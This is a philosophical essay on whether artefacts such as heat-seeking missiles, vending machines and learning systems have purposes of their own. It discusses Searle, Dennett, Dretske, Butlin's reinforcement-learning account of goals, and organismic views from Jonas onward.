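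Searle, Fodor and Dretske all hold that human minds have original intentionality and that ordinary machines do not. Dennett disagrees, but he explains why the view is tempting. An encyclopaedia holds information about thousands of things only as a tool that people made for their own use. It is still a tool if someone puts the text into a computer that answers typed questions. A chess computer that tries to beat its user and hide its plans seems to be a tool as well. These examples suggest that nothing an engineer adds could give a machine purposes that it does not owe to people, but Dennett considers this a persuasive theme and not really an argument.

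### Thirsty lawns and falling stones

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle compares three statements. Someone who says "I am thirsty" reports a real desire to drink, which has what Searle calls intrinsic intentionality. Someone who says that the French words "j'ai grand soif" mean "I am very thirsty" is also speaking literally, but the words' intentionality is derived, because they mean this only because French speakers use them that way. Someone who says "my lawn is thirsty" is speaking figuratively about a lawn that needs water. The lawn has only "as-if" intentionality, which Searle does not count as intentionality at all.

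Searle treats maps and pictures like the French words, but thermostats and carburettors like the lawn. By this standard, a pilot who says that a missile is trying to reach the plane is speaking figuratively. A map in the missile's memory could have derived intentionality, because it would really represent the ground, but the missile's "trying" would not even be borrowed. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) had already explained that people find such figures of speech natural because tools extend their users' purposes.

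By "intrinsic" Searle means real, rather than merely apparent or the result of other people's attitudes. He does not mean "non-relational", the sense in which the moon has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only in relation to the earth. His usage is closest to the independent sense, but he also requires a real mental state. A missile's pursuit can therefore be intrinsic in the structural sense without having intrinsic intentionality in Searle's sense.

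Searle argues that anyone who denies the difference between intrinsic and as-if intentionality will find minds everywhere. A dropped stone falls a distance of

s = ½gt²

or about 20 metres in the first two seconds. One could say that the stone wants to reach the centre of the earth and follows this rule to get there. Since everything in the universe behaves with some regularity, one could describe everything in this way.

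This shows that there must be a line somewhere, but not that everything without a mind falls on the same side as the stone. A missile, unlike a falling stone, corrects its errors, so we can call it goal-directed without crediting it with a mind. Searle is more convincing about beliefs. He points out that a belief can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and that none of these descriptions could apply to a thermostat.

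Searle's best-known argument concerns computers. He imagines someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, receiving Chinese questions and following English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program would not understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that the person lacks.

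Some critics replied that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. A missile is more like this robot than like the room, since it has a sensor and fins. Searle answered that the person in the room could receive symbols from the camera and send others to the motors without knowing that they were doing so. We can imagine this person inside a missile, reading one dial and setting another according to a printed table. The missile would still turn whenever the aircraft did, even if the person didn't know that the first dial measures the rotation of the line of sight, or that there is an aircraft outside. The example makes it hard to believe that the missile understands what it is chasing. But the missile is still goal-directed, because that depends on how the aircraft's heat affects the fins, not on what anyone inside knows.

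### Could a manufactured thing have purposes of its own?

Searle denies that thermostats have minds, but not because they are manufactured. Asked whether a man-made machine could think, he answers "obviously, yes", provided that it duplicates the relevant causes in the brain. A machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, he says, and one with a different chemistry might too. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied ever holding that a computer can't be conscious because it has transistors instead of neurons. He objects to the idea that running the right program is enough to produce a mind.

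*Artefacts*, part of a textbook on computers and thought, imagines that scientists synthesise human beings from living tissue. These people would presumably have pains, desires and purposes like anyone else's, even though somebody made them. The textbook suggests another reason why a machine's goals may be shallower than a person's. A medical diagnosis program may explain why it asked a question by citing the hypothesis it is checking, and then some higher goal, but its explanations end with producing the answer its user requested. A doctor may also want to relieve suffering or find the case fascinating. This difference is in the kinds of goals they have, so it would remain even if somebody had synthesised the doctor.

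Searle later developed a more radical argument about machines. As John Preston explains it, computation consists in handling symbols, but physics alone does not make anything a symbol, so a device computes only if someone assigns it that role. In a missile, perhaps three volts stand for a rotation of three degrees a second only because an engineer decided so. But the radiation changes the voltage, and the voltage moves the fins, whatever the voltage stands for. So the missile's pursuit of heat need not depend on people in this way, even if its calculations do.

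Dretske argued in 1985 that if a computer's symbols have meaning only because of people's intentions, that meaning is irrelevant to what the computer does. In the identical rockets, for example, the same signal might mean "drone on the left" to one firm and "fire on the left" to the other, but it moves the fins by the same amount. By contrast, someone who believes a pan is hot seems to reach for a cloth because of what the belief is about. For a missile to have a goal of its own in Dretske's sense, the meaning of its states would have to help explain what it does.

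### The coin detector that went to Panama

Dennett once suggested to Fodor that they discuss a very simple mistake, a vending machine accepting a worthless metal disc. Fodor immediately replied that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that such artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett thought this reply showed what they really disagreed about, and he made the vending machine his main example.

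A drinks machine contains a device for recognising US quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Certain worthless discs also put it into Q. People call these mistakes, but the laws of physics explain them just as well as the successes. The device counts as a quarter detector that sometimes errs, rather than a detector of quarters-or-discs that never does, because of the shared intention of the people who design, build, own and use it.

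Suppose someone moves a vending machine designed for US quarters to Panama, where it is used to collect quarter-balboas. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck quarter-balboas from the same metal stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines could not distinguish the two. The machine therefore accepts the same objects as before, but accepting a US quarter now counts as a mistake.

| Object inserted | What the device does | In the United States | In Panama |
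|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | accepts it | correct | mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | accepts it | mistake | correct |
| Worthless disc of the right kind | accepts it | mistake | mistake |

When the device's job changes depends on how it came to be in Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi franchise chose it because it could recognise quarter-balboas, Dennett thinks that even the first one it accepts is a correct identification. If it arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, but later ones may mean something once people notice that the device is useful and put it to work. He doubts that a memory would settle the matter, since the device's job could have changed even if it carried a counter showing ten years of American coins.

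Searle, Fodor and Dretske can accept all of this, since they already think that a vending machine's meanings come from people. But the device responds to discs of the same weight, thickness, diameter and material in both countries, much as the identical rockets steer towards heat whichever firm owns them. The example therefore supports the view that people decide whether a missile is after aircraft or fires, but it does not show that their intentions decide whether it is after heat.

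Dennett disagrees with the others when he applies the same rules to people. Suppose a man called Jones travels to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. When he sees one, he might mistakenly believe he is seeing a horse, or correctly believe he is seeing a schmorse. Believers in original intentionality think there is a fact about which he believes, however hard it may be to discover. Dennett thinks interpreters can consider Jones's history and his new surroundings, as they would for the coin detector. If this leaves two interpretations equally good, he thinks no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

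### The robot that guards a sleeper

The coin detector is simple, and a more sophisticated machine might not depend on people in the same way. Dennett therefore imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for more than four hundred years, and the sleeper can't rely on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move out of the way if somebody decided to build a motorway through it, so the sleeper builds a giant robot to house the capsule.

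The robot has to find energy, recognise danger and make its own plans, because its designer will be unconscious. It may have to compete or form alliances with robots that guard other sleepers. Its plans may take a century to carry out, and some may be bad for its designer. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission and serve a different one. Dennett opposes the view that all this planning and deciding is still only as-if or borrowed because the robot exists to protect its designer.

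Dennett then compares the robot with the biologist Richard Dawkins's picture of organisms as survival machines for their genes. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The robot has only derived intentionality because someone designed it to serve an end, and this remains so however intelligent it is and whatever further goals it forms.
2. If being designed makes the robot's intentionality derived, it does the same for anything that natural selection has designed.
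3. Natural selection designed human beings, in effect as machines for preserving their genes.
4. Human intentionality is therefore derived in the same way as the robot's.

People can ignore their genes' interests, for example by using contraception, but the robot can also act against the sleeper's interests. So the ability to disobey does not make human purposes original if the robot's are derived. Dennett first says that our intentionality derives from our genes, but he then corrects this because genes can't plan or represent anything, and they benefit from the design process without doing any designing. The designer is natural selection, and he thinks that if anything has original intentionality, meaning intentionality that derives from nothing else, natural selection does.

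Dennett accepts that a machine's purposes are derived, but argues that ours are too. His argument therefore supports treating missiles and people alike, but not the 1943 claim that a target-seeking torpedo is intrinsically purposeful. Rosenblueth and colleagues grouped torpedoes with cats because both use signals from a target to correct their course. Dennett's comparison of robots with people is independent of theirs, since it rests on both being products of a design process.

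The comparison with humans somewhat weakens the case for calling a missile's purpose "merely" borrowed. Dennett regards human intentionality as derived but real. If he is right, the fact that a missile's purpose is derived does not show that it is only apparent.

The argument is less damaging to Searle than to people who think a machine lacks purposes because it was built. Searle would reject the first premise. He would say the robot lacks intentionality because it relies on a program, not because someone designed it. He could also accept that natural selection produced brains and still hold that brains have causal powers the robot lacks. Dennett needs a further argument against him about what those powers are and why a robot could not have them.

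### Can natural selection lend anything?

Unlike a programmer, natural selection has no plans or wishes, so it may seem to have no intentionality to pass on. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, mentions this difference but does not rely on it. He thinks Dennett's comparison could still hold if selection explained human intentionality in the same way that a programmer's design explains a computer's, and his objections concern whether it does.

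One of them draws on the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose an animal has a daughter with a useful new trait and a son without it. The son dies, while the daughter survives and passes the trait to her own daughter. According to Sober, mutation and inheritance explain why the granddaughter has the trait, and the son's death is irrelevant. He concludes that selection eliminates animals but does not create their traits. Karen Neander replies that selection can help explain a trait when changes accumulate over many generations. Nanay does not try to settle this dispute but points out that Dennett needs Neander to be right.

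Even that would not be enough. Nanay's white shirt is white partly because he managed not to spill coffee on it, but nobody would say its colour was "derived" from his care. He thinks a designer has a stronger connection with a product. The fact that someone designed a corkscrew to open bottles is enough to explain why that is its function. Selection cannot explain a particular heart's function so directly, because it acted on the hearts of earlier animals. We must first know that this heart is the same type of thing as theirs.

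Nanay argues that there is no good way to establish this without already mentioning function:

- If hearts belong together because their function is to pump blood, the explanation is circular.
- If they belong together because of their shape, fish hearts and malformed hearts cause trouble.
- If they belong together because of common descent, an eagle's wing should be the same type of thing as an ancient amphibian's foreleg.

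He thinks that counting only recent ancestors still relies on the idea of function, because how far back to go depends on how long selection has favoured the part for the same job. He concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a way that a person's is not, but he leaves open whether computers can think.

Nanay's contrast between artefacts and hearts relies heavily on the corkscrew example. If a designer's intention is not always enough to settle what an artefact is for, as cases like the chimney-seeking missile and the nylon mop suggest, then artefacts differ less from hearts than Nanay supposes. Dennett in particular would reject the contrast, since he gives designers no final authority over functions.

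A simpler objection is that making something that has intentionality is different from lending it intentionality. In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), Aizawa and Adams consider four claims that Dennett seems to make: that people lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that there is no distinction between the two, and that nothing has original intentionality. They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The second and third claims also conflict, because it is hard to see what "only derived" could mean if there is no distinction.

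Aizawa and Adams think that street signs and other artefacts get their content from thoughts, but they deny that thoughts get theirs from genes in a similar way. People may be born with some representations, but the genes do not use them, so they are not representations for the genes. A council that puts up a sign to Oxford already has Oxford in mind, whereas genes never had a thought of a horse to pass on.

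A surgeon who removes a cataract may be the reason a patient can see a horse, but the surgeon's intentions do not make the patient's experience an experience of a horse. Likewise, natural selection may have produced creatures that can think about horses without making the content of their thoughts derived. This seems right, and it undermines the inference from selection to derived intentionality. The same point applies to missiles. Engineers build a missile, but to show that its directedness is borrowed, we would have to show that what it is directed at depends on what people have in mind, as with the road sign.

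*The holy grail of cognitivism* (Menary, 2010) concludes that the distinction between derived and underived representations is unimportant for understanding cognition. Menary notes that Adams and Aizawa accept that the two differ only in how they get their content, not in the content itself. His conclusion may be true for a psychologist studying how people use maps, but the distinction matters here because asking whether a missile's purpose is its own is partly asking where the purpose comes from.

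### Does Dennett assume what he wants to explain?

Dennett explains a creature's intentionality by how natural selection designed it. Matthew Ratcliffe thinks this explanation presupposes the intentional stance. To find a design in the history of the heart, Dennett has to ask why selection "chose" hearts for pumping blood and not for their rhythm, which means treating selection as if it had reasons. If talk of design makes sense only because of this, Dennett cannot use design to explain intentionality without already relying on the intentional stance. Ratcliffe compares the result to Kant's view that people have to judge organisms as if they had purposes, and concludes that Dennett has not given the purely naturalistic account he wanted.

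Dennett answers much as he did about the Martians, arguing that biologists who described natural selection without mentioning reasons would miss a real pattern. Animals whose hearts pumped better had more offspring, whether or not anyone described this as a choice. People would then be using the intentional stance to find a pattern that exists without it.

Natural selection settles what a heart is for more clearly than what a perceptual signal means. A frog that snaps at flies will also swallow a lead pellet, so it is unclear whether selection designed its eye to signal flies or small dark moving things. A missile that chases a flare poses much the same problem. Many animals, including fish and people, are very sensitive to shapes with vertical symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that in nature such a shape usually means that another animal is facing you. The detector might therefore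 signal "vertical symmetry" or "someone is looking at you". Dennett thinks that knowing what such a detector is useful for can make one interpretation better than another, but that where two are equally well supported there is no fact about which is right. So he can't argue that a falcon differs from a missile because natural selection gave the falcon a perfectly definite goal.

David Beisecker, another philosopher sympathetic to Dennett's general approach, thinks Dennett was too quick to dismiss original intentionality. He thinks the notion can help distinguish grades of mentality and has a place in an account much like Dennett's. "Original" would then refer to something a creature or machine can do, so machines would not be ruled out just because somebody made them. Dretske had already suggested what that ability might be.

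### Acquiring a goal by learning

When Dennett described the robot to him, Dretske replied that it would probably acquire some meanings of its own by learning during its first days or years. He thought people could create an artefact that later acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory behind this reply. For a thing's behaviour to count as action, Dretske requires that

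- an inner state of the thing varies with some feature of its surroundings;
- the thing learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state; and
- it learns this partly because the state varies with that feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. It already has a visual state that occurs when it sees red pellets, and it learns to peck when it is in that state. If the state had not reliably indicated red pellets, the bird would not have learned to peck in response to it. So what the state indicates helps explain why the bird pecks. Dretske thought this was missing in computers.

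A missile with a fixed guidance law satisfies only the first condition. Its sensor signal varies with the direction of the heat, and the signal moves the fins, but the missile never learned to respond this way. An engineer knew what the signal indicated and connected the parts accordingly. The missile's purpose is therefore borrowed by Dretske's standard, even though its pursuit of the target is intrinsic in the structural sense.

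Dennett objected that learning is not the only kind of trial and error. If a bird's successes and failures over a few weeks can give its states a meaning of their own, he argued, then its ancestors' successes and failures should be able to do the same for the states it was born with. Dretske responded by denying that there are innate beliefs or concepts, which is a large concession. The objection also applies to missiles. Suppose a firm connects sensors to fins at random, tests the results and copies whichever circuit hits its target most often. The copies never learn anything, but their wiring comes from trial and error much like the bird's.

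Butlin accepts Dretske's learning requirement without claiming to have fully justified it. He thinks the better defence of it is that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. This would distinguish a missile that discovers how to intercept aircraft from one whose engineers already knew how and built the rule in. He doesn't find it satisfying to defend the requirement just by saying that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents.

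Fodor objected to Dretske's account of mistakes. Suppose a missile learns to chase aircraft and later follows a flare. Dretske would call this an error because the missile's inner state came to mean "aircraft" during training. But if a flare had produced the same state during training, the missile might have learned to respond to aircraft or flares, and following a flare would then be no error. Whether the missile has made a mistake therefore depends on when training ends, and Fodor questioned whether anything marks that point, for a missile or an animal.

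A real change can occur without a sharp boundary. Children learn to read, though there is no exact moment when they become able to. However, the objection does show that learning may not give a state the perfectly definite meaning Dretske had hoped for. A missile could have acquired a goal through its own history even if that history did not determine whether the goal was to hit aircraft or hot objects.

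### Functions without goals

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to satisfy. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Its developers used supervised learning, in which the training procedure compares the program's answer for each picture with the correct one and adjusts the program to make the correct answer more likely. AlexNet develops internal patterns that occur when it receives pictures of pandas, for example, and it learns to answer "panda" because those patterns correlate with pandas. It therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin thinks it has a function, as a heart does, but no goal.

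He contrasts this with reinforcement learning. Here a system receives a numerical reward after each action instead of the correct answer, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. An action that earns nothing may therefore be worthwhile because of what it makes possible. One method, called Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually lead to and corrects it using

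error = reward + γ × estimate for the best next action − estimate for this action

where γ is a number that can make later rewards count for less. Suppose that a simulated missile has to swing wide, which earns nothing, before it can turn in and hit an aircraft, which earns 10. Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at zero, and let each correction remove half the error.

| | Estimate for swinging wide | Estimate for turning in |
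|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| After the first flight | 0 | 5 |
| After the second flight | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After the third flight | 4.5 | 8.75 |

The first hit raises only the estimate for turning in. On the second flight, swinging wide leads to a situation now valued at 5, so the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the estimate for swinging wide rises by half of that. This passes credit for the hit back to the step that made it possible. The system learns to swing wide because of where that leads, which Butlin calls sensitivity to instrumental value. He counts something as an agent, and as having goals, only if it learned to choose its outputs through a process that was sensitive in this way.

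His account gives different answers for missiles that might look alike in flight. The table extends it to five ways of producing their steering.

| How the missile got its steering | Did it learn? | Was the learning sensitive to later consequences? | Does it have a goal, on Butlin's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers built in a fixed law | no | no learning took place | no |
| Engineers showed it the correct turn for each situation | yes | no | no |
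| It tried different turns and received rewards for hits | yes | yes | yes |
| It learned from rewards, and engineers then stopped it from learning further | yes | yes | yes |
| It learned to copy the turns of a missile trained by rewards | yes | no | no |

The first row follows Butlin's treatment of a robot programmed to move efficiently through a maze. Each turn helps it get out, but it never learned to make those turns, so he does not count it as an agent. He says the same of a program that plans its moves using a model of the world supplied by its programmer. The missile in the fourth row still has a goal because its past learning continues to explain what it does.

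Butlin uses "goal" in a narrower sense than the one that covers governors and simple missiles. For him, a system has a goal when its history has created a standard by which the whole system's actions succeed or fail. A missile with such a history could make a mistake by its own standard, which the simple missile seemed unable to do. If flares appeared during its training and it received rewards only for hitting aircraft, a later turn towards a flare would be a failure. But if every hot object in training was an aircraft, its rewards fit "reach hot objects" just as well as "reach aircraft", and Fodor's problem returns.

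An emphasis on history also has the odd consequence that two physically identical missiles can differ in whether they have a goal. Reward training might lead one missile to the same line-of-sight law that engineers build into another. If engineers then stopped the trained missile from learning, the two could be physically identical and respond to every aircraft in the same way. On Butlin's account, only the trained missile would have a goal. He accepts this kind of consequence because he thinks that agency depends on a thing's history as well as its current dispositions. But knowing which missile had been trained would not help an engineer predict what either would do next.

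Designers also influence the goals of a missile that learns. They no longer have to know how to intercept an aircraft, but they still choose what earns a reward. If they mean to reward hits on aircraft and mistakenly reward hits on anything hot, the missile may acquire a goal that none of them wanted but that still results from what they did. A falconer can also teach a bird to chase a drone by rewarding it with meat, but the falconer did not have to make meat rewarding to the bird.

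## Can a device have its own purpose if nothing is at stake for it?

Meat rewards a falcon because falcons have to eat. Falconers weigh their birds before flying them, since a well-fed falcon may ignore a pigeon that a hungry one would chase. A missile that engineers train with rewards has no comparable need, and it is no worse off if it earns no reward. Some philosophers think a thing without needs can't have a purpose of its own. They mean "own" in the beneficiary sense, which requires that the thing itself can gain or lose.

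### Serving a purpose and having one

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), Hans Jonas made an early and influential case of this kind against the 1943 paper. He noticed that people describe machines in words taken from the human work the machines replace, and then describe human beings in words taken from the machines. Once a torpedo does a helmsman's job, people say the torpedo seeks its target, and before long they call the helmsman a kind of feedback device.

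Jonas's main objection was that Rosenblueth and colleagues had confused serving a purpose with having one. A taxi driver serves the passenger's purpose of reaching the station and also has a separate purpose, such as earning a living. A self-driving taxi would serve the passenger just as well, but on Jonas's view it would have no purpose of its own. Likewise, a missile only serves the purpose of the people who fired it.

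A defender of the 1943 paper could answer that a bullet serves people too, and that the missile differs from it by correcting its own course. Jonas did not think this was enough. Feedback connects sensing and moving, but an animal with only these two abilities would have no reason to go anywhere, because it also has to want something. A falcon sees a pigeon just as clearly after a meal as before one, but it has less reason to chase it. Feedback explains how the falcon stays on course during a hunt, but doesn't explain why it hunts.

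An engineer could partly imitate a want by adding a switch that lets a missile pursue aircraft only when its battery is low. Something besides the sensor and the fins would then determine whether the missile pursued a target. Jonas would not have called this a want, because a missile loses nothing when its battery runs out. His argument therefore depends less on a missing part between the sensor and the fins than on an animal's need to stay alive, which makes its wants matter to it.

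Jonas traced this need to metabolism, the constant exchange of matter and energy between an organism and its surroundings. An organism exists only as long as it keeps up this exchange, so its existence is always at risk, whereas a machine still exists when it is switched off. Jonas thought that an animal's concern for what it does begins with this risk, and that even the simplest living things have some trace of that concern.

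Some animals, like machines, can almost completely stop and later start again. When a tardigrade, a tiny animal found in moss and water, dries out, its metabolism falls almost to nothing, and it can revive years later if it gets wet. Jonas could reply that the revived animal must start feeding again or die, while a missile taken out of its crate doesn't have to do anything to stay in existence. This seems right, but it means that the two differ in how they stay in existence when active, not in whether they can stop.

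Another question is how to tell which things have this concern. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas held that the reality of purpose is grounded in phenomenology, the study of experience as one lives it, and not in scientific explanation. People know from their own lives what it is to need something, and they can recognise need in other living things. But they also readily see purposes where there are none, and some see one in the missile. If concern is to distinguish falcons from missiles, it would help to have a test for it that doesn't depend on feeling kinship with falcons.

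### Parts that keep one another going

Several biologists and philosophers have looked for that test in the way organisms are put together. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living cell as autopoietic, or self-producing. Its chemical reactions make the components that carry out those same reactions, including the membrane that holds them together. At the time they denied that such systems had any purpose, but Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) combined this theory with Jonas's philosophy to argue that organisms really have purposes. They claimed to move beyond Kant's unstable position, which was only that people must judge organisms as if they were purposes.

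Matteo Mossio and colleagues developed a related account based on constraints, which are things that channel a process without being used up by it. A blood vessel, for example, constrains the flow of blood. In an organism, constraints depend on one another. The heart drives blood through the vessels, the vessels carry it to the lungs, and the lungs supply the oxygen the heart needs. Each part is there partly because of what it does for the others. Mossio and colleagues take this to be purpose without a designer, because the organism's activity helps to explain why the organism exists.

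Barandiaran and Rama explain how such an arrangement sets standards. The liver, the lungs and the rest of the body can't maintain themselves unless the heart pumps. They also need it to pump at a certain rate, which changes with what the body is doing. A heart that pumps too slowly is therefore failing by a standard that comes from its own body, whatever a doctor thinks.

This helps explain how a broken wing can be a fault in a falcon, even though crossed wires seemed to be a fault in a missile only because of what people wanted. On the organisational account, the two are faults in different senses. A falcon with a broken wing can't get the food that maintains its eyes, its gut and its other wing. A missile with crossed wires turns away from heat, but every part of it stays as sound as before.

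A rough energy budget shows what the falcon has and the missile lacks:

reserve after a hunt = reserve before it − energy spent + energy from the meal

Suppose a falcon starts with 100 units of energy, each hunt uses 20 and a pigeon supplies 50. If the first hunt succeeds, the falcon has 130 units. If the first five hunts fail, it has none left and can't hunt again. The meal also supplies the material that repairs the eyes and wings it hunts with. A missile uses up its fuel whether or not it hits its target, and a hit replenishes nothing. Both have a feedback loop that steers them towards a target, but only the falcon has a second loop, in which catching the target keeps the falcon alive.

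In *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013), the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson argues that organisms are intrinsically purposive because they act on their own behalf, while machines are extrinsically purposive because they work for their makers or users. He connects this difference with how they come about. A factory makes a missile's fins before the missile exists, whereas a falcon's wing grows only as part of the falcon.

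These accounts must address things that keep themselves going but do not seem to have purposes. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and draws in the air it needs. A whirlpool over a plughole lasts only while water flows into it, yet Bedau denies that the water is good for the whirlpool. Mossio and colleagues exclude the flame by requiring several distinct constraints that maintain one another. Barandiaran and Rama also distinguish simple cases like the whirlpool from living systems, which produce their own parts.

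If a flame has nothing at stake in burning, it isn't obvious why a system with many mutually dependent parts should have something at stake in carrying on. Bedau's objection that adding parts to a pendulum does not make it goal-directed seems to apply here too. Jonas could answer that organisms are concerned about their own existence, but it is hard to find evidence of concern in a bacterium or a cabbage. The alternative is to say that having a stake is nothing more than depending on one's own activity in this complicated way. A missile would then plainly have no stake, but someone who thinks it has a goal can ask why having a goal should require a stake.

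### What follows when an action fails

Barandiaran and Rama offer a partial answer by turning from bodies to behaviour. They begin with the view that a goal is an attractor, as the bottom of the bowl is for the ball. On the simplest version of this view nothing could ever fail, because whatever state a system ended up in would count as its goal. The main goal of every living thing would be to die. To leave room for failure, they examine the whole course of an action and set out three requirements:

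- *Initiation.* The behaviour begins, perhaps gradually, to take its shape from the goal. Someone who happens to find a 50-euro note was not walking down the street in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
- *Modulation.* The agent makes up for disturbances and can switch to another method if something blocks the first.
- *Termination.* Success leads on to something else the agent has reason to do. After a failure, the agent tries again in a way that takes account of the failure, or gives up and turns to a related goal.

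Their example is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. The guest looks in the fridge and the pantry, tries a shop, finds ginger ale in a café, and then returns to look for the glass. The table compares this search with the flight of a simple heat-seeking missile.

| | The guest | The missile |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | sets out to find ginger ale | starts turning once its sensor picks up heat |
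| Making up for disturbances | walks round people in the way | steers back after a gust |
| Switching methods | tries the café when the shop has none | has no other method |
| After success | looks for the glass | has blown up |
| After failure | could settle for iced tea | flies on until it falls |

The missile meets the first requirement and half of the second. It lacks a second method, but not because it is a machine, since an engineer could add a radar. The engineer could also program it to look for another aircraft after losing one, which seems to meet part of the third requirement. But Barandiaran and Rama don't think it is enough for a machine to halt when it finishes a task or to record that it has failed. They think nothing follows for a machine when it fails at a goal its designers attributed to it. For the guest, the drink belongs to a network of habits and goals that make up who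 the guest is, and repeated failures can disturb that network.

An experiment with babies shows how this account would identify a mistake. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and a baby of between 8 and 12 months finds it each time. The adult then hides the toy at place B while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby reaches for A. Reaching is one of several activities, including looking, sitting and moving the arm, that normally work together in the search for the toy, but here they are not properly coordinated. Babies do much better if they are standing when the adult hides the toy at B, and the error usually disappears at around 12 months. The simple missile has no wider search that following a flare could conflict with, although its behaviour may look similar to the baby's.

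This account explains well why the baby's error is the baby's own, but it does less to show that machines can't make such errors. Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a river bed, which guides the water that keeps carving it deeper, and they locate the agent's standards in a web of habits that sustain one another. In animals, this web depends on a living body. But if the web itself sets the standards, a robot with a metal body might have them too, provided its habits grew stronger with use and relied on one another.

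### Does every tool presuppose an agent?

Nahas challenges the comparison between machines and organisms on different grounds. He objects to what he calls artefact models of purpose, which explain how an organism can have purposes by treating it as something like a designed object. One of his targets is the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who said in 1974 that biology had solved the problem of purpose. Mayr held that organisms are goal-directed because a genetic program controls them. In his account, natural selection produces and modifies the program, and each organism follows it as it develops.

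Nahas thinks that this gets the order of explanation backwards. Explaining what a kitchen knife is for means explaining why it is used in an activity such as cooking and how it helps the cook reach a goal. The knife's purpose therefore presupposes an agent who already has a goal. If someone then explained the cook's goals by treating the cook as a very elaborate knife, the cook would need another agent to serve, and the same question would arise about that agent. So some purposes must not depend, as a knife's does, on another agent's goals.

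This is a strong argument against anyone who tries to explain all purposes as the purposes of tools. It is less effective against Rosenblueth and colleagues, whom Nahas treats as a leading example of the artefact model. Their comparison of animals with machines was based on feedback, and signals from a ship can steer a torpedo whether or not anyone has given it a goal. Nahas shows that any extrinsic purpose a missile has depends on agents, but not that its pursuit of heat is an extrinsic purpose.

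Nahas relies on a claim he finds in the continental European critics of cybernetics, that a goal must originate in an agent to whom one can ascribe it. He describes an agent as something that pursues a way of life, which consists of many goal-directed activities that fit together over a life cycle. A falcon hunts, preens, courts and guards its eggs, and each activity makes more sense in light of the others. A missile has only one activity, which isn't part of a way of life.

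But Nahas already mentions goal-directed activities when he describes a way of life. If these can exist outside a way of life, the missile's pursuit may be one of them. If they can't, he has explained agents by their goals and goals by their agents. He could accept this and say that the two have to be understood together, just as we can't fully understand the parts of a conversation without the whole. Even so, someone who says that a governor or a missile has a goal is using a wider concept, not making a mistake about agents. Nahas has shown only that missiles lack the kind of goal that has a place in a life.

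Nahas thinks Mossio's theory concentrates on how purpose is physically realised and so takes too narrow a view of what goals can explain. The ecological approach he prefers accounts for more of what goals can explain, but it risks leaving unclear which things it applies to, because it treats agency as something people can simply observe. This is a serious weakness in the case of the missile, since many people who watch one chase an aircraft would say they had observed agency.

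### Stinging bees and missiles that repair themselves

A worker honeybee, like a missile or a spawning salmon, can destroy itself in achieving its goal. When the bee stings a mammal, its barbed sting catches in the skin and tears out of its body, and the bee dies. Stinging does nothing to keep the bee alive, so if an agent has a purpose of its own in acting only when the action helps to maintain the agent, the bee has no purpose of its own in stinging.

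One reply is that the sting helps to maintain the colony the bee belongs to. Mossio and colleagues dealt with reproduction in a similar way, since it often harms an animal more than it benefits it. They treated parents and offspring as parts of one organisation that lasts longer than any of them. However, the same reply can be made for the missile. A ship's crew keeps its missiles dry and in working order, and a missile that destroys an attacking aircraft keeps the crew alive. If the bee has a purpose because it belongs to a colony that maintains itself, the missile seems to have one because it belongs to a ship that maintains itself. One could insist that the missile's purpose really belongs to the ship, but by the same reasoning the bee's purpose would really belong to the colony.

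A better answer is that the bee has spent its life feeding, keeping warm and replacing its own tissues, and it loses all this when it stings. The missile never had anything like this to lose. On this view, an agent must be able to gain or lose something to have purposes of its own, but a particular action need not benefit it. People who give up their lives for somebody else also act for purposes of their own.

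This preserves the claim that only things with a stake have purposes of their own, but the stake then explains less. If the bee can have a goal that does it no good, its stake in staying alive doesn't explain why its goal is to drive off the intruder. Something else must explain that, perhaps the way the bee follows the intruder and keeps attacking, and a missile pursues an aircraft in much the same way. Having a stake is then only a condition for having purposes at all, and a defender of the feedback account may wonder what it adds to an explanation of the behaviour.

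A machine might also meet the requirement. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger already secures its own energy, though not its own parts. A hypothetical drone could go much further by bringing down aircraft and melting their metal to make new fins, sensors and motors for itself, as well as new parts for the equipment that makes them. Hunting would sustain this drone much as it sustains a falcon.

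| | Corrects its course | Makes and maintains its own parts | Does this action help to keep it going? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon chasing a pigeon | yes | yes | yes |
| Honeybee stinging a bear | yes | yes | no |
| Heat-seeking missile chasing an aircraft | yes | no | no |
| Scrap-hunting drone chasing an aircraft | yes | yes | yes |

The organisational account does not rule the drone out for being made of metal or for having designers. Living things can have designers too. In 2010 researchers put a genome they had synthesised into a bacterial cell, and the cell grew and divided. If bacteria have a stake in finding food, it would be odd to deny that these bacteria do. If the drone's designers meant it to defend a city, its purpose would be intrinsic in the beneficiary sense but not in the independent sense.

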